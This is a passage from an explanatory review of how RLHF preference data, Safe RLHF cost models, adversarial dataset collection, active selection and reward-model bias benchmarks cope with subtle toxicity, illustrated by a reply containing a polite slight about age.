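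The specific judgements also trained a better detector. Glaese and colleagues measured the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen violation above a randomly chosen acceptable conversation. This probability was 0.85 for a model trained on one rule at a time and 0.77 for a model trained on a single safe-or-unsafe label. With half the training data, the rule-by-rule model still reached 0.81. Needing less data matters for subtle toxicity because good examples are scarce and unpleasant to collect.

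Asking about a specific harm may help partly because it directs the rater's attention. Raters who looked for harm in general had all the specific rules in their instructions, yet they were less likely to provoke violations of a given rule than raters assigned only that rule. This tested how well raters provoked violations, not how well they noticed them, but it suggests that a direct question about stereotypes will work better than a line about stereotypes deep in a guideline. General questions are still useful because they turned up at least 19 conversations with harms that none of the specific rules covered.

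Checking a conversation against every rule takes a lot of rater time. To avoid tiring the raters, Glaese and colleagues gave each of them at most five rules per conversation in these checks, so covering 23 rules would take five raters, or ten if two people judge each rule. They therefore usually had a rater judge a conversation against only one rule, which takes less time but leaves most conversations without a judgement on stereotypes.

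Training on rule judgements also did not make Sparrow better at following the rules about stereotypes, microaggressions and insults, although the trained model broke the targeted rule in only 8% of hostile conversations overall. Glaese and colleagues suggest several causes. They had collected less data on these rules to protect raters' well-being, and Sparrow could find web pages that supported a stereotype. Many of the people who chose the best reply had also never done the rule-judging task, so they may have picked replies that broke a rule without realising it. Sparrow's reward added a score for general preference to the rule scores, so a useful reply could still earn a high reward if it contained a slight that raters hadn't noticed.

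Some bias also can't be seen in any single reply. A chatbot might recommend patience for older applicants and never for younger ones, and a rater who sees one reply would have little reason to object. Glaese and colleagues asked Sparrow questions about people from different groups where the text did not contain the answer, so the right response was "I don't know". They scored how stereotyped its answers were on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means balance. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.10, with larger increases in a few categories, including age.

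These results are for a 2022 chatbot. Current models are far more capable, but each extra rule still requires another judgement. An AI judge can make those judgements cheaply, if it detects subtle toxicity.

### Harm labels and a limit on cost

For *Safe RLHF*, developed at Peking University, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers check each reply against 14 categories of harm and label it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The workers then compared two replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so the data can record that one reply is both more helpful and more harmful than the other.

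Dai and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness choices. They trained a second scorer, the cost model, on the harm comparisons and the safety labels. For a pair in which A is unsafe and B is safe, its loss is

−ln sigmoid(C(A) − C(B)) − ln sigmoid(C(A)) − ln sigmoid(−C(B))

where C is the cost of a reply. The first term pushes A's cost above B's. The other two push A's cost above zero and B's below it, so zero becomes the boundary between unsafe and safe. An ordinary reward model has no such boundary.

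Training then has to maximise reward while expected cost stays at or below a limit:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ −d

R is the helpfulness score, and d is a number the developer sets, with a larger d making the limit stricter. To enforce the limit, the algorithm subtracts λ times the cost from R. It raises λ while the average cost is too high and lowers it once the chat model meets the limit.

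Suppose reply A has a cost of 0.5 and reply B a cost of −1.5, and the chat model writes A with probability p. The average cost is 0.5p − 1.5(1 − p), or 2p − 1.5. If the limit on average cost is zero, p can be as high as 0.75. A's reward is 1.2 points higher than B's, so training pushes p up to 0.75 if we ignore the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The chat model could then make the remark about age in three out of four replies and still satisfy the constraint. Lowering the limit to −1 would reduce this to one in four.

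The average also covers all the training prompts, so very safe answers about cooking can offset slights in answers about hiring. Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint for every reply, but replaced it with a limit on the average because it is hard to guarantee in training that every possible reply will comply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee even the average limit.

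The share of harmful replies on the researchers' own test prompts, as judged by crowdworkers, nevertheless fell from 53.08% to 2.45% over three rounds. The starting model, Alpaca-7B, was small and had received little safety training. After the first round, the researchers added new prompts designed to provoke the model.

Dai and colleagues also tested the question more directly by having workers compare the first round's replies again and give one overall preference. Workers agreed with each other 61.7% of the time on overall preference, compared with 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on harmlessness. Training on the overall preferences made the model more helpful, but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

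In a larger follow-up, *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) found a smaller benefit. They collected both kinds of preference and used them to train three Alpaca models of different generations. The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained model won against its starting version.

| Starting model | Harmlessness, one overall question | Harmlessness, separate questions | Helpfulness, one overall question | Helpfulness, separate questions |
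|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 86.1% | 86.5% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| Alpaca2 | 88.6% | 94.0% | 84.3% | 87.4% |
| Alpaca3 | 86.8% | 92.5% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

The models trained on separate preferences won every comparison, though the Alpaca1 result on harmlessness is almost a tie. These models also used Safe RLHF, while the others used ordinary RLHF, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from asking separate questions.

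Ji and colleagues expanded the harm categories to 19, including insults and discrimination, and added three levels of severity. Minor harm is brief, affects individuals and needs no outside help to repair. A rater who flagged the remark about age at all would probably grade it as minor. A moderation model trained on these labels had the most trouble recognising minor harm, the grade that matters most for mild slights. It correctly identified 47% of minor cases, compared with 85% of moderate ones. It may have graded some of the missed cases as more severe rather than safe, since it caught 94% of unsafe replies overall.

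*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that when both replies are harmless, the comparison still forces the cost model to give one of them a higher cost. That is true, although the safety labels should keep both costs below zero. The paper also argues that the cost model penalises certain terms regardless of context, and prints two safe replies that the model rated as unsafe. Such a model could penalise a reply that warns the employer about age discrimination and pass the polite remark about "people that age".

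*Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the comparisons with a model trained directly on labelled replies, and that model scored both printed examples as safe. However, Dai and colleagues had tried using a safety classifier's output as the cost and found that it reduced harm much less than their combined design. Two selected examples are not enough to show which approach works better.

Safe RLHF takes more rater time than asking for an overall preference. Four replies to a prompt make six pairs, so an overall preference question requires six comparisons. Safe RLHF requires twelve, plus a safety label for each reply that covers 14 categories. This work captures the objection to reply A only if the rater notices the slight. Otherwise the rater labels A "safe", the loss pushes the cost model's score for A below zero, and the constraint treats the remark as acceptable.

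### Marked passages and written reasons

A safety label or broken rule still applies to the whole reply, so raters could also mark the words they object to, as HateXplain's raters did, and say why. In reply A, a rater might mark "people that age" and write that it assumes older people learn slowly. A developer could then delete the clause containing those words, repair the sentence and ask raters to compare the two versions. Both would give the same advice, so the raters' choices would measure how much they penalize the slight alone.

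*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* tests a related idea in a much simpler setting. People compare mushrooms that differ in color, shape and weight, then say which one they prefer and which features mattered. The learning method also uses what people leave out. Someone who mentions only color and shape probably doesn't care about weight, so the method can treat weight as irrelevant.

This is reasonable for mushrooms, because all their features are easy to see, but it could go badly wrong with reply A. A rater who writes "good interview questions" and doesn't mention the slight may have missed it, and a method that treats omission as indifference would learn that the slight doesn't matter. If the same rater had chosen A without comment, it would at least have remained unclear whether the slight mattered.

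When raters do explain their choices, their written reasons are also unreliable. Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 explanations from one preference dataset with the features their method found in the same pairs. About 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features. This is good evidence that the explanations are informative, but many are brief or vague, and people are often poor at describing why they chose something.

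Marking and explaining take longer than clicking on a reply, but a developer can limit the extra time by requesting them only when a rater reports harm. This would give a precise record of the slights that raters notice but no information about the ones they miss, because a rater who sees no harm in reply A would never reach the follow-up question.

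## Finding the subtle examples that raters should judge

A well-designed question about harm helps only if raters see replies like reply A. Most chat replies contain nothing demeaning, so a developer who wants thousands of judgements on subtle toxicity first has to find thousands of subtly toxic replies.

### Why random sampling and classifiers fall short

Suppose 0.5% of a chat model's replies are subtly toxic. A developer who samples replies at random would need about 800,000 of them to get 4,000 subtly toxic ones. If three raters judge each reply, they would make 2.4 million judgements in total.

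The labels would also be poor. In the earlier example, each rater flags a slight with probability 0.4 and a harmless reply with probability 0.05. A majority vote of three such raters would catch about 1,400 of the 4,000 slights and wrongly flag about 5,800 harmless replies, so four in five flags would be mistakes. When slights made up 5% of the batch, the same rule gave 18 correct flags for every 7 false ones. Finding a batch with a higher share of slights therefore saves money and makes the labels more reliable.

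Showing raters only the replies that an existing toxicity classifier flags can miss most of the subtle cases. Suppose the 800,000 replies include 4,000 explicitly toxic ones as well as the 4,000 subtle ones, and the classifier flags 90% of the explicit cases, 10% of the subtle ones and 1% of the rest. Raters would receive 3,600 explicit cases, 400 subtle ones and about 7,900 harmless replies. Subtle cases would make up 3.4% of the batch instead of 0.5%, but they would all be cases the classifier already recognises, and raters would never see the other 3,600 subtle cases.

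Researchers who build hate speech datasets often search by keyword for the same reason, but *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush et al., 2020) warns that this can badly skew what a dataset covers. Skewed data can also teach a model a false rule. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel et al., 2022) cites a finding that more than 93% of mentions of Jewish people in Social Bias Frames, a collection of social media posts, were toxic. A model can do well on such data by treating any mention of Jewish people as toxic.

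### People who look for errors

Another approach is to pay people to find what a detector gets wrong. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, started with a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers tried to write messages they considered offensive but the classifier would mark as safe. The researchers collected 1,000 successful messages, retrained the classifier on them and asked workers to get messages past both the new version and the original. They collected three rounds of messages this way.

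Workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 1.6 in the third. In samples of 100 messages, none of theirs contained profanity and 19% used figurative language, compared with 13% and 11% for workers who simply wrote something offensive, with no classifier to beat. When the researchers then let workers continue a conversation instead of writing a message from scratch, the score rose to 2.89. The classifier had been trained only on single messages, and a sentence that is harmless alone can be hurtful as a reply.

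Dinan and colleagues also trained a classifier on an equal number of messages from the workers who were not trying to fool a classifier. It caught 8% of the offensive test messages from the third round, compared with 50% for the classifier trained on all three adversarial rounds. The second classifier had an advantage because its training data included other messages from the third round.

The retrained classifier was more robust, but it also flagged more harmless comments. On the original Wikipedia comments, the precision and recall that Dinan and colleagues report imply that for every 100 offensive comments, it caught 86, up from 82, while its false alarms rose from about 14 to 35. Workers had looked only for offensive messages that the classifier missed, and the safe examples came from ordinary small talk, so the new data contained few harmless messages that resemble offensive ones.

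Over four rounds, Vidgen and colleagues had 20 trained annotators produce 41,255 entries, including hateful text that the model might miss and harmless text that it might flag. The first model was trained on 468,928 existing entries, yet it misclassified 54.7% of what the annotators wrote. By the fourth round, after training on the annotators' earlier entries, the model's error rate had fallen to 27.7%.

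Subtle abuse remained much harder to detect. The models misclassified 40.1% of entries in the dataset's category for it, "animosity", in the second round, 53.8% in the third and 44.5% in the fourth. Annotators were also getting better at finding weaknesses, so these figures understate the models' progress. On HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 test entries, accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, and the final model correctly classified 93% of the harmless entries. However, annotators had worked from a list of known weaknesses similar to those that HateCheck tests.

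### Minimal pairs

About 15,000 entries in Vidgen and colleagues' dataset are edited versions of other entries. An annotator changed each original just enough to reverse its label, for example by negating an attack or changing its target. The original and the edit form a minimal pair.

Someone could edit reply A to mention the time needed to teach any new starter instead of the patience needed to teach "people that age", so that the two versions differ only in the slight about age.

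That pair alone could teach the reward model to penalise the phrase "people that age" wherever it appears. The developer also needs examples that use the phrase harmlessly, such as a warning that employers often underestimate people that age.

There is some evidence that such data generalises better. Vidgen and colleagues scored models out of 100 with a measure that gives hateful and harmless text equal weight. A model trained only on the first round, which had no edits, scored 92 on that round's test and 48 on the third's. A model trained only on the second round, half of which was edits, scored 77 on both its own test and the third's. But the second round also introduced the list of known weaknesses, and the later tests contain edits. The researchers did not train a model on the same data without the edits, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the edits.

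### Letting models write the examples

A language model can produce text far faster than people can. Hartvigsen and colleagues used GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, to generate 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, with roughly equal numbers of toxic and benign statements for each group. Of these statements, 98.2% contain no profanity or slurs. Because the toxic and benign statements are balanced within each group, a classifier can't rely on the group's name and has to use the rest of the sentence.

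The researchers then fine-tuned two existing classifiers on this data. The table shows the probability that each classifier ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Test texts | HateBERT, before | HateBERT, after | RoBERTa, before | RoBERTa, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| *Latent Hatred* | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
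| Entries from Vidgen and colleagues | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ToxiGen's own test set | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The classifiers improved on all the human-written texts, but much less than on text from GPT-3. A developer who tested only on additional machine-written statements would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

Many of the labels are also wrong. ToxiGen labels each statement toxic or benign according to what the researchers asked GPT-3 to write, without a person checking each one. In a small human check of the ordinary statements, 95.2% of the benign labels were correct, but only 67.7% of the toxic ones were. In a smaller set, generated to be difficult for an existing classifier, 40.3% of the toxic labels were correct. Some text that appears to fool a classifier isn't toxic, so machine-written examples still need human raters.

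*Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models can write toxic replies that classifiers miss, and tested whether training a classifier on such replies would help it catch them. The researchers paid people to label replies from two models. They then trained a small classifier on 4,000 replies labelled toxic and an older dataset of conversations in which people provoked chatbots.

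The repaired classifier caught 78.7% of toxic replies in the hardest test set, compared with 9.8% for a classifier trained only on the older dataset. On the older dataset, recall rose slightly, from 75.2% to 78.2%. The 9.8% figure overstates the earlier classifier's weakness because the researchers had used that classifier in producing the replies it missed. Two other detectors caught 17.5% and 37.2%.

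Wen and colleagues report the repaired classifier's recall but not its false-positive rate, the share of harmless replies it flags. Suppose 50 of 10,000 replies are subtly toxic. At 78.7% recall, the classifier catches about 39. If it also flags 1% of harmless replies, it raises about 100 false alarms, and if it flags 10%, about 1,000. The false-positive rate could be high because all 4,000 added examples were toxic, so the classifier may have learnt partly to recognise the polished style of newer models. Wen and colleagues could have tested this by adding harmless replies from the same two models and measuring how many the classifier flagged.

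### Searching for a reward model's errors automatically

Researchers have since applied the same find-and-retrain cycle to reward models. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) use a reward model's own scores to search for replies it ranks wrongly, such as a rewritten version of a good reply that scores below the bad reply in its pair. They add the corrected pairs to the training data and train a new reward model. For HH-RLHF, this increased the data from 42,537 pairs to 46,790.

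On average across padding, repetition, misspelling and capital letters, the new reward models were more robust, although they did slightly worse on capitals. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH-RLHF and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another safety dataset. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

These tests change how a harmful reply looks but not its meaning, so they don't show whether the method would help with a polite slight. The search also starts from the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already ranks most confidently. If raters overlooked the remark in reply A and chose that reply, the search would treat it as good. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label the examples the search finds in an additional round, when such mistakes could be caught.

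*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports that retraining on discovered errors made RLHF more stable but took about three times the usual compute. *CHILLGuard* (2026) describes a similar cycle for guard models, aimed at implicit harm in Chinese. One model rewrites examples to make them harder to classify, the guard model trains on them, and the rewriting model then adapts to the errors that remain. The results for ToxiGen's difficult statements suggest that every round should include a check that the harder examples are still harmful.

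### Uncertainty and disagreement

Developers can also ask raters to judge the existing replies for which the reward model's predictions are most uncertain. One way is to select pairs with nearly equal scores, as *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one vote gives p(1 − p) of information about the score gap, where p is the probability that the rater picks the first reply. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.05 when p is 0.95, so a vote on the closer pair gives about five times as much information.

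Sending raters the pairs of replies that a reward model scores about equally could reveal some slights the model misses. If two replies give the same advice and only one contains a slight, a model that misses the slight will give them similar scores, and the pair will go to raters. However, if the reply with the slight also has far better interview questions, the gap in scores will be wide and raters won't see the pair.

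Another version measures disagreement between several scorers. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), several small networks each score a reply using the same internal representation from one language model. Their average is the reward, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty. If five networks score reply A at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0, the average is 1.8 and the standard deviation is 0.85, so a person should review it. If all five miss the slight and score the reply between 1.7 and 1.9, the average is still about 1.8, but the standard deviation is below 0.1 and the reply isn't sent to a rater.

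The main weakness of selecting examples by disagreement between reward models is that it can miss errors they all share. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* acknowledges this limitation in its own search, which relies on several reward models. Subtle toxicity is a likely example, since the reward models may have learnt from the same raters, who missed the same remarks. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends uncertain cases to a more capable AI judge during training. That could improve the verdicts on those cases, but the judge would never see the ones where the reward model is confident and wrong.

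The most direct recent test of selection, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found little benefit. The researchers trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation, collecting new preferences from AI judges during training. They compared choosing pairs at random with choosing them by an uncertainty-based method. The uncertainty-based method did not consistently improve harmlessness, helpfulness or instruction following, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It did help prevent one small model, Gemma-2B, from losing general ability during harmlessness training.

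This result is evidence against using elaborate selection by default, but it is weaker evidence about rare slights. Oh and colleagues drew their harmlessness prompts from HH-RLHF, where people were trying to provoke harmful replies, so even a random sample would contain many useful cases. Their method chose uncertain prompts and then the pairs with the largest predicted gap, which is the opposite of looking for near-ties. They also trained chat models directly, without measuring whether a separate reward model had learnt to detect anything new.

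*RewardUQ* (2026) criticises earlier work for judging uncertainty estimates only by how well the final system performed. For subtle toxicity, a developer could test the estimates more directly by planting known slights among ordinary replies and counting how many the method selects. Comparing that count with the number in a random sample of the same size would show whether the method finds slights or just difficult questions.

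### Reports from users

Users can report replies that no detector flagged, including on topics the developer never thought to test. Reports work best as suggestions for what raters should read, because people also report replies that are wrong, unhelpful or politically unwelcome.

The applicant is the person most likely to object to reply A, but never sees the conversation. The employer sees it, but may share the assumption about older people or be too pleased with the interview questions to complain. A low number of reports about age would therefore be weak evidence that the model treats older people fairly. Developers still need to sample unreported replies, especially in conversations about someone who isn't present.

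### New topics, models and languages

New examples may fix only the kind of error they contain. ToxiGen's 13 groups do not include older people, and its statements average about 90 characters, while the slight in reply A is one clause in a long and mostly helpful answer. Vidgen and colleagues also found that a model performed substantially worse on entries from annotators whose work was absent from its training data. It had evidently learnt some of the annotators' habits along with the signs of hate. A fair test therefore needs different writers as well as different sentences, and ideally a group missing from the training data.

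The results for newer models are more encouraging. When Wen and colleagues left out the 2,000 training replies from the model behind the hardest test set, recall on that set fell only from 78.7% to 71.6%. The classifier had learned from one model's replies to catch most toxic replies from another. But the two models' replies were closely related and answered prompts from the same dataset, and both models date from 2023 or earlier. Current models write differently, so a developer would have to repeat the test with their replies.

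There is even less evidence across languages. Vidgen and colleagues worked only in English. *CHILLGuard* combines its own data with the Chinese parts of two multilingual collections, so it does not test whether training on English examples would have been enough. Since euphemisms and stereotypes depend on local knowledge, translated examples will probably miss some of them. Native speakers would need to write new examples and check the translated ones.

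### The effect on raters

Each of these methods exposes people to demeaning text. Having three raters judge each of 4,000 toxic replies takes 12,000 readings, however the developer found the replies, but better selection concentrates those readings into less time. If 0.5% of replies are subtly toxic, a rater who reads 400 random replies a day would see about two of them. In a batch that is half toxic, the same rater would see 200 a day. Adding harmless replies makes the work easier to bear and supplies the examples needed to measure false alarms.

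Hunting for errors is even harder on annotators, who have to write abuse as well as read it. In the last two rounds of Vidgen and colleagues' project, annotators also searched hateful websites for ideas. More than half of the team had personally experienced online abuse. The researchers followed published guidance on protecting and monitoring annotators' well-being, held daily meetings, and paid £16 an hour, about 50% above the local living wage. They kept the team small partly so they could look after everyone, but this increased the risk that the data would reflect a few people's habits.

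They did not report how the work affected the annotators, so it isn't clear whether these protections were enough. A developer could find out by regularly asking raters about distress and recording how much toxic text each person has read. It could also let raters skip material or leave a task without losing pay.

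## What reward models learn about subtle harm from their training data

A reward model is trained to predict raters' choices, and it can do so without relying on their reasons. If most of the replies that raters rejected were rude, the model can predict most of their choices by scoring rude replies lower. A model that does this won't lower reply A's score for its courteous remark about "people that age."

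### Shortcuts that fit the labels

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the labels in the training data but is not what the raters were judging. Suppose raters choose the less harmful reply in each of 1,000 pairs. The worse reply is openly rude in 900 pairs and polite but demeaning in the other 100. A reward model that detects only rudeness gets the 900 right and guesses on the rest, getting about half of them right, so its accuracy is about 95%.

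Training puts little pressure on the model to learn to detect slights. A model that guesses has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on each pair. Detecting rudeness removes nearly all of that loss on the 900 rude pairs. On the 100 subtle pairs, suppose that 70% of the votes go to the harmless reply, as in the earlier example of a forced choice. Even a perfect reward model can then do no better than predict 0.7, which gives an average loss of 0.61, or 0.08 less than guessing. Over the whole dataset, detecting rudeness reduces the loss about 76 times as much as detecting slights does, because the rude pairs are nine times as common and the raters' agreement on them makes the reduction per pair about eight times as large.

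Reward models can learn other shortcuts besides rudeness. When a user asks for something harmful, the better reply usually declines, so a reward model can do well by favouring refusal phrases. This doesn't help it choose between replies A and B, which both answer a reasonable question. Group names can also become a shortcut for reward models, as they can for toxicity classifiers. If raters find a dialect ruder than mainstream English with the same meaning, the model can learn to penalise the dialect.

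A reward model may rely on several shortcuts and still be somewhat sensitive to meaning. Its accuracy on ordinary test pairs doesn't measure how much each contributes, because those pairs usually come from the same source as the training data and share its correlations.

### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers test whether a feature affects a reward model's score by scoring two texts that differ only in that feature, such as reply A with and without the slight.

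The size of a score gap means little across models, since each has its own scale. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found that changing a pronoun from "he" to "she" moved the score for an occupation by about 27 points on average in one model and by 0.002 in another. They therefore count how often a model scores one version higher, and convert that share, p, to log-odds:

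ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds are 0 when the model favors each version half the time and 0.41 when it favors the first version 60% of the time. The percentages below are converted back from log-odds.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 models on safety, stereotypes, social norms and ethics. Sixteen are dedicated reward models, and the rest are chat models used as implicit reward models. They examined five of the dedicated models closely, choosing ones that do well on RewardBench, a standard benchmark that checks whether a reward model gives the better of two replies a higher score.

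### Discrimination and stereotypes

The safety test pairs a safe reply with an unsafe one, using machine-written examples from the Gretel dataset. Four of the five models scored lower on discrimination, which includes ageism and microaggressions, than on the other four categories. ArmoRM and Eurus each ranked 76.4% of the discrimination pairs correctly, INF-ORM 81.4% and Skywork 85.7%. The same four models scored between 90.5% and 96.4% on information hazards, such as leaks of personal data.

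The category has only 161 pairs, so each of these figures could be off by about six percentage points. INF-ORM did less than one point better on its next-weakest category, which could easily be chance. The gap of more than ten points between discrimination and information hazards is less likely to be chance, and it appears in all four models.

Even so, these accuracies may overstate how well the models detect subtle harm. In Ghazaryan and Dönmez's published example, the safe reply steers the user away from a discriminatory request and the unsafe reply goes along with it. A reward model could rank that pair correctly by recognising the refusal, but Reply A would not give it that clue.

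StereoSet, a second dataset, comes closer to implied harm. Each example gives a short description of a person, then one sentence that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. Both sentences make sense in context. The table shows how often each model gave the higher score to the sentence that contradicts the stereotype.

| Reward model | Race | Religion | Gender | Profession | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
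| Skywork-8B | 57% | 60% | 36% | 42% | 49% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 54% | 54% | 33% | 39% | 46% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 56% | 56% | 37% | 39% | 47% |
| InternLM2-7B | 67% | 67% | 48% | 52% | 59% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 50% | 58% | 36% | 40% | 45% |

Skywork looks neutral overall because its biases run in opposite directions and cancel out. It chose against the stereotype in about 605 of the 1,054 pairs on race and religion, but in only about 437 of the 1,069 on gender and profession. The total is about 1,042 of 2,123, or 49%, so a developer who saw only that figure might conclude that the model had no bias to correct.

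The pattern extends beyond these five models. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favored gender stereotypes and 12 favored occupational ones, while none significantly favored the opposite. On race, seven favored the stereotype and seven favored the opposite. The results on religion are less certain because StereoSet has only 78 pairs on religion. Among the five models, only InternLM2's result clearly differs from an even split.

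Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that current preference data reduces racial and religious stereotypes but not gender and occupational ones. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training models on different data. The models may also prefer some stereotypical statements because they sound likely, since a typical statement about a profession can fit both a stereotype and the facts. StereoSet has no category for age, so these results don't show how the models would score a remark about older people.

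A reward model could also avoid stereotypes by ignoring the context. To test this, Ghazaryan and Dönmez paired the stereotypical sentence, which was relevant to the context, with an irrelevant one. Four of the five models scored the stereotypical sentence higher in 87% to 95% of pairs. InternLM2, which avoided stereotypes best in the table above, scored the irrelevant sentence higher in 56% of pairs. OffsetBias, a reward model outside the five that was trained on data meant to remove bias, did so in 69%. If such a model were used to pick the best of several replies, it might reject a relevant answer because of the group it mentions.

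### Results that depend on the test format

InternLM2's odd behavior mostly disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an instruction to continue the text. It then chose the irrelevant sentence only 13% of the time, but its overall rate of choosing against the stereotype also fell, from 59% to 45%. In the original format, the user's message contained only a description of a person, unlike most chats that reward models learn from.

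Format mattered even more in the tests of ethical judgement. On questions about which of two situations is more pleasant, the five models initially scored between 41.7% and 58.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The prompt asked whether "the following situation" was pleasant, and the models scored the description as if it were the answer. When the prompt asked for a description of a pleasant situation, accuracy rose to between 69.3% and 78.7%.

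The commonsense morality questions had a second problem. About half of the pairs joined two unrelated stories, so the models were not comparing an acceptable action with a similar unacceptable one. On correctly matched pairs with a suitable instruction, all five models scored at least 95.9%, and INF-ORM rose from 39.4% to 99.6%. Ghazaryan and Dönmez conclude that the near-chance scores reflect the format and are not evidence of differences in ethical judgement. Scores on long Reddit posts, which have no matched partner, stayed close to chance in both formats.

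A reward model's results on a pronoun test can depend on more than the pronoun. WinoGender is a set of sentences about 60 occupations, with versions that use "he", "she" or "they". The Skywork reward model scored the male version higher in 73% of pairs, but in 61% when an instruction to complete the sentence came first. Changing the batch size reversed between 2% and 20% of the models' choices, because the score gaps were often as small as the rounding errors. In some pairs, changing the pronoun to "they" also changed "was" to "were", so the two versions differed in grammar as well as gender.

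The tests of gender bias also gave conflicting results. A reward model can evidently treat "he" and "she" alike and still favor gender stereotypes. ArmoRM had almost no preference between the two pronouns on WinoGender, but it favored gender stereotypes on StereoSet more strongly than the other four models did.

A reward model can also score well on a test of social norms without having learned the norms. On Moral Stories, all five models had to favor behavior that follows a norm without being told what it was, and they were right between 88.0% and 95.1% of the time. But each option describes the consequences as well as the action. In one example, a man who buys a new toothbrush gets a compliment, while a man who uses his partner's loses the relationship. A reward model that simply gives higher scores to good outcomes would get this right even if it hadn't learned the norm.

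### Benchmark rank

Developers often choose a reward model by its rank on RewardBench. Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared those ranks with their own results for the 24 models with published scores. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match, −1 when one reverses the other and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Result compared with RewardBench score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy on safety, norms and ethics | 0.80 |
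| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 |
| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 |
| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 |

The correlation for gender is not statistically significant and comes largely from mixing two kinds of model, so it does not show that better reward models are more sexist. Chat models acting as implicit reward models show little gender preference and tend to rank lower, while dedicated reward models favor gender stereotypes at every rank. Among the 13 dedicated models with published scores, the correlation is 0.18, which is also not significant.

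The result for race is stronger among dedicated models, at about 0.73. Across the 24 models, however, the link disappears within families that share a base model (the language model from which the reward model was built). A developer who moves to a higher-ranked model in the same family therefore has little reason to expect fewer racial stereotypes. The five closely studied models are also related. Three start from versions of Llama 3, and INF-ORM was trained on data derived from Skywork's, so their biases may not have developed independently.

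### Positive wording and disputed labels

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) looked more directly at what reward models learn from one dataset. It compared two small reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Both were trained on general preference data, but only one was also trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 Turbo labeled each text for 19 features, and a regression estimated how many points each feature added to the reward model's score when the prompt and the other features stayed the same.

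Harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points in the first model and raised it by 2.09 in the second. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The model therefore seems to have learned something about harm from HH-RLHF and to have come to rely less on eloquence. However, the regression accounts only for harm that GPT-4 Turbo detected. If GPT-4 Turbo missed the slight in reply A, the analysis would count the reply as harmless.

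The second model had learned from the 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs, but in 26% of them it still gave the higher score to the reply that the human had rejected. Both models contradicted the human choice in 18% of pairs, and only the second model did in the other 8%.

Some of these failures are probably labeling errors. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked correctly, but on only 34% of those that both ranked wrongly. Real disagreement among raters also contributes. If 74 out of 100 raters would choose the same reply in every pair, a reward model that always chose the majority's reply would still contradict 26% of single votes. The 26% therefore can't be treated as an error rate without more votes on each pair.

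The results on tone are more worrying for subtle toxicity. The reward model's preference was more likely to differ from the human's when the rejected reply had positive features, such as eloquence or a positive tone. Revel and colleagues also report that rewriting texts to sound more positive often made the mismatch with human choices worse. Reply A is the kind of reply the model is likely to misjudge, because it is fluent, friendly advice that a rater might reject for the slight. The model had only 435 million parameters, though, so the effect may be weaker in the much larger reward models that developers use now.

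### Penalties for explaining the harm

A reward model that reacts to sensitive wording can also penalise a reply that explains why a remark is harmful. *HARM* (Vecchi, Britto and colleagues, 2026) tested this with explanations of posts from Social Bias Frames. Four language models each explained every post three times: once from the post alone, once with a label saying how offensive people had found it, and once with that label plus the targeted group and the stereotype that human annotators had identified. This produced 370,788 explanations of 30,899 posts.

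Vecchi and colleagues asked people to rank explanations of each of 200 posts by faithfulness. For offensive posts, people ranked the explanation informed by the stereotype above the one informed only by the label 59% of the time. Two reward models, ArmoRM and URM, did so only 28% and 23% of the time. The models also tended to give higher scores to text that automatic detectors classified as inoffensive, and lower scores to text with negative sentiment.

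One explanation of reply A might be that the phrase "people that age" implies older workers learn slowly. These results suggest that some reward models would score this explanation below a vaguer one that only calls the remark inappropriate. A chat model trained to earn high scores could then become worse at explaining subtle harm, though Vecchi and colleagues did not train such a model.

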